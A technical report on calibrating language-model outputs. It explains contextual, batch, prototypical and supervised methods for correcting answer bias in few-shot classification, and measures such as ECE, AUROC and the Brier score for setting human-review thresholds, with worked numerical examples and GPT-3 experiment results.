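# Calibrating Language Model Outputs for Few-Shot Accuracy and Human Review

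## The two meanings of calibration, and the measures used to test it

In work on language models, "calibration" means correcting or checking the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. It can have either of two aims. One is to remove the model's bias towards certain answers, which can raise its accuracy. The other is to match the model's confidence to how often it is right, so that people know which answers to check. A method that achieves one aim may not help with the other.

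### From next-word probabilities to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The same model can classify text if given a suitable prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sorting film reviews by sentiment. The prompt contains the review "Subpar acting." with the label "Negative", then "Beautiful film." with the label "Positive", then the new review "Amazing." with a blank for its label. OpenAI's GPT-3 assigns probabilities to the words that could fill the blank, and the program compares those for "Positive" and "Negative".

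This is few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a handful of worked examples in the prompt and its parameters (the numbers set by training) do not change. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, whose probabilities stand for the classes. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. Zhao and colleagues ignore those other tokens and rescale the label probabilities to sum to one, giving 0.75 and 0.25. The answer is "Positive", and 0.75 can serve as its confidence score.

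A confidence score is any number used to estimate the chance that an answer is right. It can come from label words, from a percentage the model states in its reply, or from a program's count of how often repeated answers agree. Programs usually pick tokens partly at random, so it is somewhat unclear which chance the score should estimate. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the chance that one particular response is right from the chance that the model solves the question over repeated tries. A model might solve a question in six tries out of ten and still produce a response that is plainly wrong. A reviewer who has only one output needs to know the chance that this output is right.

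### Answer-bias correction and confidence calibration

The few-shot literature took the word "calibration" from measuring instruments. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues compare GPT-3 to a voltage meter or weighing scale that needs zeroing before use, because its outputs lean towards some answers whatever the input. They say their goal is distinct from statistical calibration, which they describe as "aligning a model's confidence estimate with its true accuracy". To keep the two meanings separate, this report calls the lean "answer bias" and the adjustment of answer scores to remove it "answer-bias correction". Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, is one such correction. It divides each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer gets for a dummy input such as "N/A".

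Confidence calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. In general, P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1.

Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews, half of them positive. It labels 50 "Positive" and 50 "Negative", always with confidence 0.95, and gets 40 of each right. It doesn't favour either label, but its accuracy is only 80%. Lowering every confidence score to 0.80 would make its confidence match its accuracy without changing any labels. Now suppose 51 of 100 reviews are positive, and a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.51 every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it labels every review "Positive".

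### Measuring confidence against accuracy

No finite set of answers can test calibration at every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. For a well-calibrated model the points lie along the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they fall below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, a limit that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the numbers into account by averaging the gaps with the bins weighted by size:

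ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence.

In an example with twenty answers, ten have confidence 0.9, and seven of those are right. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and six of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

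With only ten answers in a bin, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would still produce seven or fewer right answers about 7% of the time by chance. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If eight of the 0.6 answers were right instead of six, both bins would be off by 0.2 and the ECE would be 0.20. But if all twenty answers were in one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. As a check on the effect of binning, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports ECE with ten bins of equal width and again with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces the bins with a smoothed estimate.

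A more basic problem is that a score can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for finding errors. Thirteen of the original twenty answers (65%) are right. If all twenty have a confidence of 0.65, the ECE is zero, but right and wrong answers have the same score. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, warns against relying on ECE alone for this reason, as do Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence, its ECE fell, but its confidence scores did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

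The usual measure of that ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The original twenty answers form 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 28 of them and ties in 45, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55, which is barely better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on it for this reason, since the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale but may still put answers in a sensible order.

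The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It reflects both calibration and separation, and the same twenty answers show how the three measures can disagree:

| Confidence given to the twenty answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten (seven right), 0.6 for ten (six right) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2450 |
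| 0.7 and 0.6 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2250 |
| 0.65 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |
| 0.55 for every right answer, 0.45 for every wrong one | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.2025 |

Changing 0.9 to 0.7 fixes the calibration but does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The flat 0.65 has a better Brier score than the original 0.9 and 0.6, although it does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a part that falls as separation improves. For the original scores, the calibration part is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Removing it improves the Brier score by more than losing the very weak ordering worsens it. So a better Brier score does not by itself mean that a reviewer will find more errors.

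*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores the stated confidence of 15 frontier models with the Brier score and reports that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Strictly, this ranking mixes calibration with separation. The table's example of 0.55 and 0.45, with perfect separation but poor calibration, is extreme, but milder versions occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that several open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families had confidence scores that separated right from wrong answers well and yet had high ECE.

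### Origins

Scoring stated probabilities long predates language models. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance every time would have matched the observed frequency, but it would have scored a worse 0.42. Brier saw that matching the observed frequencies was not enough, and that the most useful forecasts tend to be near 0 or 1. Platt (1999) trained a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to turn its raw outputs, which were not probabilities, into probabilities. Guo and colleagues (2017) studied calibration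 in modern neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer design but much more overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5% compared with 4.9%.

Guo and colleagues found that ECE grew as they made networks deeper and wider, though they did not claim to have shown a cause. Newer networks are not always worse calibrated, however. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrated deep learning, cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer image architectures were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Language models are still overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered study (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance) in which commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy, with a larger gap on hard tasks. The models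 were underconfident on the easiest tasks.

### Which answer to give, and whether a person should look

A system acts on probabilities by comparing them with thresholds, and two kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. A classification threshold determines which answer the system gives, and with two label words the default is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues show a sentiment prompt under which GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability so often that the default produced many false positives. A threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy on their validation data.

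A review threshold determines whether a person checks the answer. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.60 for a film review. A classification threshold of 0.68 would change the answer to "Negative" without requiring human review, whereas a review threshold of 0.68 would keep the answer "Positive" and send it to a person for checking. With two classes, answer-bias correction in effect moves the classification threshold. Confidence calibration matters for the review threshold. For example, Guo and colleagues say that a medical diagnosis network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

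Two quantities describe what a review threshold achieves. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted outputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both. With a review threshold of 0.8 on the original twenty answers, the system accepts the ten at 0.9, so coverage is 0.5. Three of those ten are wrong, so selective risk is 0.30. The error rate with no review is 0.35, so having a person check half the answers lowers the error rate among accepted answers by only 0.05.

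With the score that gives right answers 0.55 and wrong answers 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 accepts all thirteen right answers and sends all seven errors to a person, for a coverage of 0.65 and a selective risk of zero. The score's very high ECE does no harm here, provided that someone has used marked examples to set the threshold. Someone who read the scores as probabilities and chose 0.8 would send all twenty answers for review. This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that a score rank answers coherently, not that it be a true probability. Ranking limits how good the trade-off between coverage and risk can be, while calibration helps people choose a threshold from the scores alone.

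A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage, which lets us compare scores directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted these curves for an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they accepted the images with the highest class probability. It was more than 20% when they used a score based on how much the network's output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

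*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) formally sets out two ways to pick a point on such a curve. An organisation can fix the highest selective risk it will tolerate and accept as many outputs as that allows, or it can fix coverage and minimise the risk. Staffing often determines the choice. If a team's review budget is 200 of the 1,000 outputs that arrive each day, coverage must be at least 0.8, whatever the error rate.

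### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the two corrections rest on different kinds of evidence. A mathematical result holds for every model that meets its assumptions. Geifman and El-Yaniv prove a bound on selective risk that assumes later inputs come from the same distribution as the labeled examples, and that assumption may well fail in a working system. Benchmark experiments test models on questions with known answers, so they can show how large an effect is, but only for those models and questions. Training experiments change the model itself, and comparing it with an otherwise identical model can show whether the training caused the change in its confidence.

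None of that involves a reviewer. In a simulated review queue, researchers take outputs already marked right or wrong and count how many of the errors a given threshold or budget would send to a person. Studies of human reviewers are needed to find out whether the person would then notice those errors. Records of systems in use come closest to the practical question because they include real workloads and deadlines, but so much changes at once in a working system that it is hard to attribute any gain to the confidence scores.

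## How correcting answer bias changes a few-shot prediction

Answer bias can be described with Bayes' rule as the prior probability that the prompt gives each label. Correction methods estimate this prior from the model's outputs and remove it from the answer scores. They differ mainly in how they estimate it, so they fail in different situations.

### The prior implied by a prompt

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a review is positive depends on how common positive reviews are and on how well the text fits a positive review rather than a negative one. A model's answer probabilities combine the same two ingredients. Write C for the prompt, x for the new input and y for a label. Then

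P_model(y | x, C) ∝ P_model(x | y, C) × P_model(y | C)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". The last term is the implied prior. The true probabilities obey the same rule with true values in place of the model's. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, combine the two versions to get

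P_true(y | x) ∝ P_model(y | x, C) × [P_true(x | y) / P_model(x | y, C)] × [P_true(y) / P_model(y | C)]

The first bracket corrects errors in the model's estimate of what the inputs in each class look like. The second replaces the implied prior with the label's real share. Most methods leave out the first bracket and assume that all labels are equally common, so that

P_true(y | x) ∝ P_model(y | x, C) / P_model(y | C)

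The corrected answer is then the label whose probability is highest relative to its implied prior.

The implied prior is hard to measure because a classification prompt always has something in its input slot. In theory, the prior is the average of the answer probabilities over all possible inputs, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each input. Nobody can compute that average, so the methods approximate it using a stand-in for the full set of inputs, such as a dummy word, a string of random words or a batch of real inputs.

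### Contextual calibration with two classes

Contextual calibration uses a dummy word to measure answer bias. Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the new review in their film-review prompt, which contains one negative and one positive example. GPT-3 assigns a probability of 61.8% to "Positive" and 38.2% to "Negative". Since "N/A" has no sentiment, they reason that the split should be 50–50 and treat the difference as answer bias. The figure would change with different examples, order or wording, so each prompt needs its own measurement.

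For every real review, the program then divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label got for "N/A". Here are two reviews that the uncorrected model would both call positive:

| Probability of "Positive" | "Positive" score after division by 0.618 | "Negative" score after division by 0.382 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.971 | 1.047 | Negative |
| 0.65 | 1.052 | 0.916 | Positive |

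The review at 0.60 flips to "Negative" because the model gives "Positive" a lower probability for this review than for the input "N/A" (0.618). If p is the probability of "Positive" for a review, the corrected answer is "Positive" when p / 0.618 is greater than (1 − p) / 0.382, which simplifies to p > 0.618. With two classes, the correction therefore just moves the classification threshold from 0.5 to 0.618.

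The threshold of 0.68 in the previous section came from a different prompt, so it is not a second estimate of the same quantity. Zhao and colleagues also needed the correct answers to find it, whereas contextual calibration does not use them. In their test on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics, contextual calibration came surprisingly close to an "oracle" that used labelled data to find the best multiplier for each class.

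With any number of classes, the correction has the form

q = Wp + b

where p is the list of label probabilities and q the list of corrected scores. Contextual calibration sets b to zero and makes W a diagonal matrix, with one divided by each label's dummy-input probability on the diagonal. Platt and Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of formula for confidence calibration, but they fitted its parameters to labelled data. Zhao and colleagues get theirs from three dummy inputs, whose probabilities they average: "N/A", the empty string and the placeholder that some models use for a hidden word. That costs three extra runs of the model per prompt.

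Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the dummy-input probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two classes whose probabilities sum to one, both methods give the same threshold, but with three classes the answers can differ. Suppose the dummy input gives three labels 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a real input gives them 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Division produces 1.20, 0.63 and 1.50, so the third label scores highest, while subtraction produces 0.10, −0.15 and 0.05, so the first does. Division favors labels with low dummy-input probabilities more than subtraction does. The researchers found that division worked better for classification, while subtraction worked better when the model generated free text and the correction covered about 50,000 possible first tokens.

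### Other estimates of the prior

In a multiple-choice test the answers change from question to question, and some are simply worded in a rarer way than others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of asking for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but if the option reads "U.S. of A." it prefers "Canada", because several ways of writing the right answer share the probability and this one is rare. Their correction, domain-conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information), scores each option by

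P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

where x_domain is a short phrase that conveys the type of task without the question. For "The bar closed because", the phrase is just "because". For a question-answering set it is "? the answer is:". Suppose that "Canada" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the phrase, while "U.S. of A." has 0.001 and 0.00002. The ratios are 2 and 50, so the rare wording wins.

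The method needs no data beyond a template, and it computes one extra probability for each answer option. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to estimate the probability of an answer with no text before it, so their estimates varied wildly. Holtzman and colleagues therefore put a task phrase before the answer.

Labels of several tokens create a problem for contextual calibration. Many programs use only the first token, which doesn't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens solves that, but it gives long labels tiny probabilities whose ratios can vary widely. For example, if a one-token label goes from 0.20 for the dummy input to 0.40 for a real one, its ratio is 2. A three-token label that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00006 has a ratio of 6 and is chosen, although it is still very improbable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating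 Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, take the nth root of each probability before dividing, where n is the number of tokens in the label. The long label's ratio then falls to 1.8, and the short label is chosen. Without this step, contextual calibration scored close to zero on several of their datasets with long labels. Holtzman and colleagues divide whole-answer probabilities without taking roots and still gained on most of their multiple-choice sets, so the problem seems to depend on the kind of answers.

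Domain-context calibration replaces the dummy word with words from the task. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, point out that the vocabulary of a subject can favour a label, a bias that "N/A" can't reveal. Medical notes, for instance, contain many words that go with "sick" more than with "healthy", even when the patient is well. On a set of tweets split almost evenly between hateful and neutral, the open model GPT-J favoured neither label when given random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets.

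Their method draws random words from unlabelled inputs to make a text of average length, does this 20 times, and divides by the average:

P_model(y | x, C) / [(1/20) × Σ P_model(y | random text j, C)]

With a prior of 0.95 for "hate", the corrected model labels a tweet hateful only if its original probability of "hate" is above 0.95. The correction requires 20 extra runs per prompt, and about 50 unlabelled texts gave a stable estimate.

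Batch calibration does away with artificial inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's scores for each label over M real, unlabelled inputs:

prior(y) = (1/M) × Σ P_model(y | x_i, C)

The model has to score those inputs anyway, so the correction needs no extra runs, and about ten inputs were enough for good results. If inputs arrive over time, a running mean updates the estimate after each batch:

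new estimate = n/(n+1) × old estimate + 1/(n+1) × average of the latest batch

where n is the number of batches so far. If the first three batches have average "Positive" probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.62, the estimate goes from 0.70 to 0.65 and then to 0.64. A review at 0.66 would therefore be negative in the first batch and positive in the second. Someone who needs consistent answers would have to wait for the estimate to settle or go back over the early ones.

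Zhou and colleagues describe their correction both as dividing by the average probability and as subtracting the average log-probability. The two methods give slightly different results. For two reviews with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first sets the threshold at 0.70 and the second sets it at 0.75.

### Fitting a boundary to data

Prototypical calibration clusters inputs by their answer probabilities instead of estimating a prior. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, assume that inputs of the same class get similar probabilities and so form a cluster. They collect the log-probabilities of the labels for a set of unlabelled inputs and fit one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per class. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between assigning inputs to clusters and adjusting the clusters. Because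 it can settle on a poor solution, they run it 100 times from different starting points.

The clusters have no names at first. To match them to labels, the program chooses the pairing in which the clusters have the highest total average log-probability for their assigned labels. It uses the same total to pick the best of the 100 fits. A new input then gets the label of the cluster that makes its scores most likely:

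answer = the label of the cluster n with the highest Gaussian(log p; μ_n, Σ_n)

Here log p is the input's list of log-probabilities, and μ_n and Σ_n are the cluster's mean and spread. The fit also estimates each cluster's share of the inputs, but Han and colleagues discard those shares when predicting, since the inputs used for fitting may have a different class mix from the ones to classify.

Supervised calibration, the method that Gundem and colleagues propose, makes use of the labels already in the prompt. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by that of a reference label. If m_c is the log-odds of class c, the corrected value is

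L_c = w_c × m_c + b_c

with a slope w_c and an intercept b_c for each class other than the reference. To get training data, the program uses some of the prompt's examples to classify the rest. With four examples, it can put two in a shorter prompt and ask the model about the other two. There are 12 ordered ways to choose the two, which gives 24 answers with known labels. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting probabilities to labelled outcomes, then finds the slopes and intercepts.

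So few examples could easily produce a bad fit, so Gundem and colleagues add two restraints. The first penalizes a fit if the corrected answer to the same input changes with the examples in the shorter prompt. The second limits how far the slope and intercept can move from 1 and 0, the values that leave the model's answer unchanged. This limit is tighter when the model classifies the held-out examples more accurately. For the final answer, the program averages over many shorter prompts. With four examples, classifying 256 inputs took 23 seconds with one sampled prompt and 135 seconds with six, compared with about 10.5 seconds for methods that only estimate a prior.

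| Method | Treatment of the answer scores | Data beyond the prompt | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Divides by the scores for dummy inputs | None | Three per prompt |
| Domain-conditional PMI | Divides by the answer's probability after a task phrase | None | One per answer option |
| Domain-context calibration | Divides by the average score for random task words | About 50 unlabelled texts | Twenty per prompt |
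| Batch calibration | Removes the average score over real inputs | About 10 unlabelled inputs | None |
| Prototypical calibration | Picks the most likely cluster | More than 500 unlabelled inputs in Zhou and colleagues' tests | None if the inputs to classify also supply the clusters |
| Supervised calibration | Applies a slope and an intercept to the log-odds | None | Many, both for fitting and for each answer |

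### How each method moves the decision boundary

Zhou and colleagues compare the methods by plotting each input as a point, with one label's score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The uncorrected decision boundary is the diagonal line where the two scores are equal. Contextual calibration multiplies each score by a constant, which rotates the line around the origin. With the "N/A" example, the boundary becomes P(Positive) = 1.618 × P(Negative). Batch calibration subtracts a constant, which shifts the line without turning it. Zhou and colleagues also put domain-context calibration in this group, although Fei and colleagues' original formula divides rather than subtracts. Prototypical calibration draws a curve between its clusters.

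Whether calibration rotates or shifts the decision boundary depends on the choice of axes. Taking logarithms turns division into subtraction, and Gundem and colleagues show that contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all shift the boundary on a log-odds scale. For "N/A", the log-odds of "Positive" are ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48. A review with a 0.60 probability of "Positive" has log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting 0.48 gives −0.08 (calculated before rounding), which is below zero, so the answer is "Negative". A review at 0.65 has log-odds of 0.62, and subtracting 0.48 gives 0.14, so the answer is "Positive".

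An intercept in supervised calibration shifts the boundary in the same way. The slope's effect depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a positive slope changes how extreme the corrected probabilities are, but the answer still depends only on whether the original log-odds exceed a threshold (−b/w). A negative slope reverses the answers on either side of the threshold, so that high "Positive" scores lead to the answer "Negative", which moving the threshold can't do. With three or more classes, even positive slopes can change which label is chosen, because each class can have a different slope.

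A more flexible boundary can make results less consistent. Zhou and colleagues found that the curved boundaries from prototypical calibration tended to overfit and that its results varied a lot from one set of examples to another, so they preferred straight boundaries. Supervised calibration has twice as many parameters to estimate as a method with only intercepts. Its results also varied more in Gundem and colleagues' experiments, though its average was higher.

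### When the estimated prior is wrong

A dummy input has to be neutral, and "N/A" often isn't. When Fei and colleagues used "N/A" to correct GPT-J on three sentiment datasets, the model ended up leaning slightly towards the positive class, and a longer string of "N/A" made this worse. Random English words of the same length did not have this effect. When Zhao and colleagues tested different dummy inputs on film reviews, all of them raised accuracy, from 66.5% without correction to between 69.1% (with "the") and 79.4% (with "the man.").

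Dummy inputs work less well on tasks that compare two sentences. In the QNLI benchmark, the model must say whether a sentence answers a question, and the dummy version replaces both with "N/A". Zhou and colleagues observed that the model then favours "entailment", the label for a match, and they suspect this is because the two texts are identical. If the dummy pair scores 0.80 for "entailment", the threshold for that label rises to 0.80, and a real match at 0.75 gets the wrong label. Random words do not solve the problem, perhaps because they form accidental links with each other and with the examples. The identical texts don't fully explain the problem, however, because corrected answers should lean away from "entailment" by this arithmetic, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe them as leaning towards it.

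Even a perfectly neutral input gives the right correction only if the classes are equally common. Suppose 90% of incoming reviews are positive and the implied prior for "Positive" is 0.618. We divide by the implied prior and multiply by the real share, as in the second bracket of the Bayes formula. The odds of "Positive" at the threshold are then (0.618 / 0.382) / (0.90 / 0.10) = 0.18, or a probability of 0.15. Contextual calibration would raise the threshold to 0.618 when it should fall to 0.15. Someone who knows the class shares, even roughly, can make this adjustment with any method that divides by a prior.

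Unequal classes harm batch calibration more because they distort its estimate of the bias. If a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, its average "Positive" probability over a batch equals the share of positive reviews. That average then contains no bias, and correcting for it removes accurate information about how common each class is.

Take a batch of 100 reviews, of which 90 are positive. The model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90 for 60 of the positive reviews and 0.60 for the other 30. It gives all ten negative reviews 0.20. With the default threshold of 0.5, every answer is right. The batch average is

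(60 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.74

so batch calibration moves the threshold to 0.74. The 30 positive reviews at 0.60 become "Negative", and accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. Averaging logarithms instead gives a threshold of 0.79 and the same 30 errors. A running mean helps only if later batches have a more even mix. If the stream stays at 90% positive, the estimate settles on the wrong value. Knowing the real share repairs this as well: the threshold drops to 0.24, and all 100 answers are right again.

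The other methods that use unlabelled inputs share some of this weakness. If most tweets in a batch are hateful, most of the random words drawn from it will come from hateful tweets. Prototypical calibration should be less affected, since it estimates the class shares separately and then discards them, but it still has to find the right clusters. In the batch above, it might mistake the groups at 0.60 and 0.90 for the two classes.

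A few labelled examples can show whether a correction is helping. Zhou and colleagues offer a version of batch calibration that subtracts γ times the estimated bias, with γ chosen for its accuracy on labelled data. A γ of 0 applies no correction, and a γ of 1 applies the normal one. For the 90% batch, a small γ would be most accurate on labelled examples with the same mix. Such a check seems worthwhile even when the classes are balanced. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that their correction lowered scores on AG News and on SST-5, a film-review set with five grades of sentiment. In both sets, the prompt's five examples already covered every class.

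All the estimates so far also assume one fixed prompt. Some systems choose new examples for each input, usually ones that resemble it, so the implied prior changes with each input. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, note that repeating contextual calibration for every input would triple the number of model runs. They instead record how low a probability the model assigned to each example's label as it processed the prompt, and train a small network on labelled data to predict the prior from those values. This saves runs but loses the main advantage of contextual calibration, which is that it needs no training data.

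### Why a threshold cannot fix a wrong ranking

A shift adds the same amount to the log-odds of every input, so it can't change how the inputs rank. Some threshold will separate positive reviews from negative ones fairly well if the positive ones mostly score higher, but no threshold will if they mostly score lower.

Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. The model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7 for 15 of the positive reviews and 0.3 for the other 35. For the negative reviews, it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7 for 35 and 0.3 for the other 15. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 gets 30 of the 100 answers right. A threshold outside that range gives every review the same label and gets 50 right, which is the most a shift can achieve, however well a method estimates the prior. A slope of −1 turns 0.7 into 0.3 and 0.3 into 0.7, which makes 70 answers right. Gundem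 and colleagues give a similar example in which a shift raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 50%, and supervised calibration raises it to 80%.

Here the error is in the first bracket of the Bayes formula. The model is wrong about what positive and negative reviews look like, and the methods that divide by a prior assume it is right. Prototypical calibration has the same problem, because it names its clusters by the model's own scores. The cluster with higher "Positive" scores gets the label "Positive" even if most of its reviews are negative.

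A method needs labels to discover that a ranking is backwards, and a prompt doesn't contain many. With two classes, Gundem and colleagues' limit allows a negative slope only when the model gets fewer than half of the held-out answers right. In a simpler version of that test with four independent examples, a model that is right 70% of the time would get at most one right in about 8% of cases, and the test would then allow a reversal that makes the model worse. The method derives 24 answers from four examples, but these are less informative than 24 separate reviews would be because they reuse the same four texts. Gundem and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet account for this dependence.

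Their clearest real case is SST-5. With eight examples, the fit for the open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct had an average slope of −0.19 and an intercept of −1.29 for "negative" relative to "very negative", and accuracy rose from 24% to 44%. Because the slope is close to zero, raising the original log-odds from 0 to 2 lowers the corrected value only from −1.29 to −1.67. On average, then, the model's score for this pair of labels has little effect on the corrected value.

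If the scores contain no information about the right answer, a negative slope doesn't help either. The model then has to produce different scores, for instance through better examples in the prompt or further training. *Beyond Performance* (2024) compares contextual and domain-context calibration with a small amount of training, which uses 16 labelled examples to adjust added parameters while the original model stays fixed. This training can change how reviews rank by score, unlike a shift, but it is no longer few-shot prompting.

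## Experiments on few-shot accuracy

Moving a threshold can only correct errors caused by answer bias, so how much it helps depends on how common those errors are. They were common in the first experiments, on GPT-3, which reported large gains. Gains were smaller and less consistent in later tests on other models, and in several of those tests contextual calibration lowered average accuracy.

### The GPT-3 experiments

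Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) on eleven tasks. Six were classification tasks: AG News, SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), TREC (six types of question), DBPedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 classes), and CB and RTE, in which the model must determine whether one text follows from another. The seventh task, LAMA, requires the model to supply a fact, such as a person's birthplace. In the other four, the model must copy a detail from a sentence, such as the airline in a flight request.

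The prompts contained 0, 1, 4 or 8 examples. The researchers drew five random sets of examples for each task and ran the model on the same sets with and without contextual calibration, so luckier examples can't explain a difference between the two. They didn't balance the classes within a set, so a prompt with four reviews might contain three positive ones. Someone who balances the examples by hand would probably start with less answer bias and gain less from calibration.

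They also measured how much the prompt affects accuracy without any correction. They took ten sets of four film reviews and tested each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 54.3%, which is close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with it last. The spread between sets stayed wide even with 16 examples, and adding an example sometimes lowered accuracy. On DBPedia, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

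### Three sources of answer bias

Zhao and colleagues trace this instability to three biases. One is majority label bias, the tendency to repeat the most frequent answers in the prompt. This bias explains the drop on DBPedia, where a model given one example often repeated that example's class. It also appeared on LAMA, where the model had to produce a fact. With four examples, 50.2% of the smallest GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

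Recency bias is the model's tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the most common answer. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although the test set was balanced. On LAMA, the model overused the answers of the last two examples nearly twice as much as those of the first two.

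Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text. DBPedia has equal numbers of entries in each class, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, the correlation between how often a class name appears on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. Word frequency accounts for less than half of the variation (0.67² is 0.45), and there are only 14 class names, so frequency is probably one of several influences.

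These biases vary between models. Tan and colleagues took a fixed set of examples, inserted one more, and measured how the implied prior moved in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. They found an "anti-recency bias", in which predictions shifted away from the label the model had just seen. This bias faded as the number of examples grew from 3 to 20. An inserted example also pulled the prior more strongly towards its own label when the model had given that label a low probability. So putting the class you want to favour last could work for GPT-3 but have the opposite effect on Qwen2.5. This is a reason to measure the bias of each prompt and model rather than assume its direction.

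### Gains for GPT-3, and cases without any

The best-known gain from contextual calibration is on AG News, where it raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt. The gain on DBPedia was larger, from 22.0% to 59.7%. The calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2% on AG News, well above the uncalibrated larger model.

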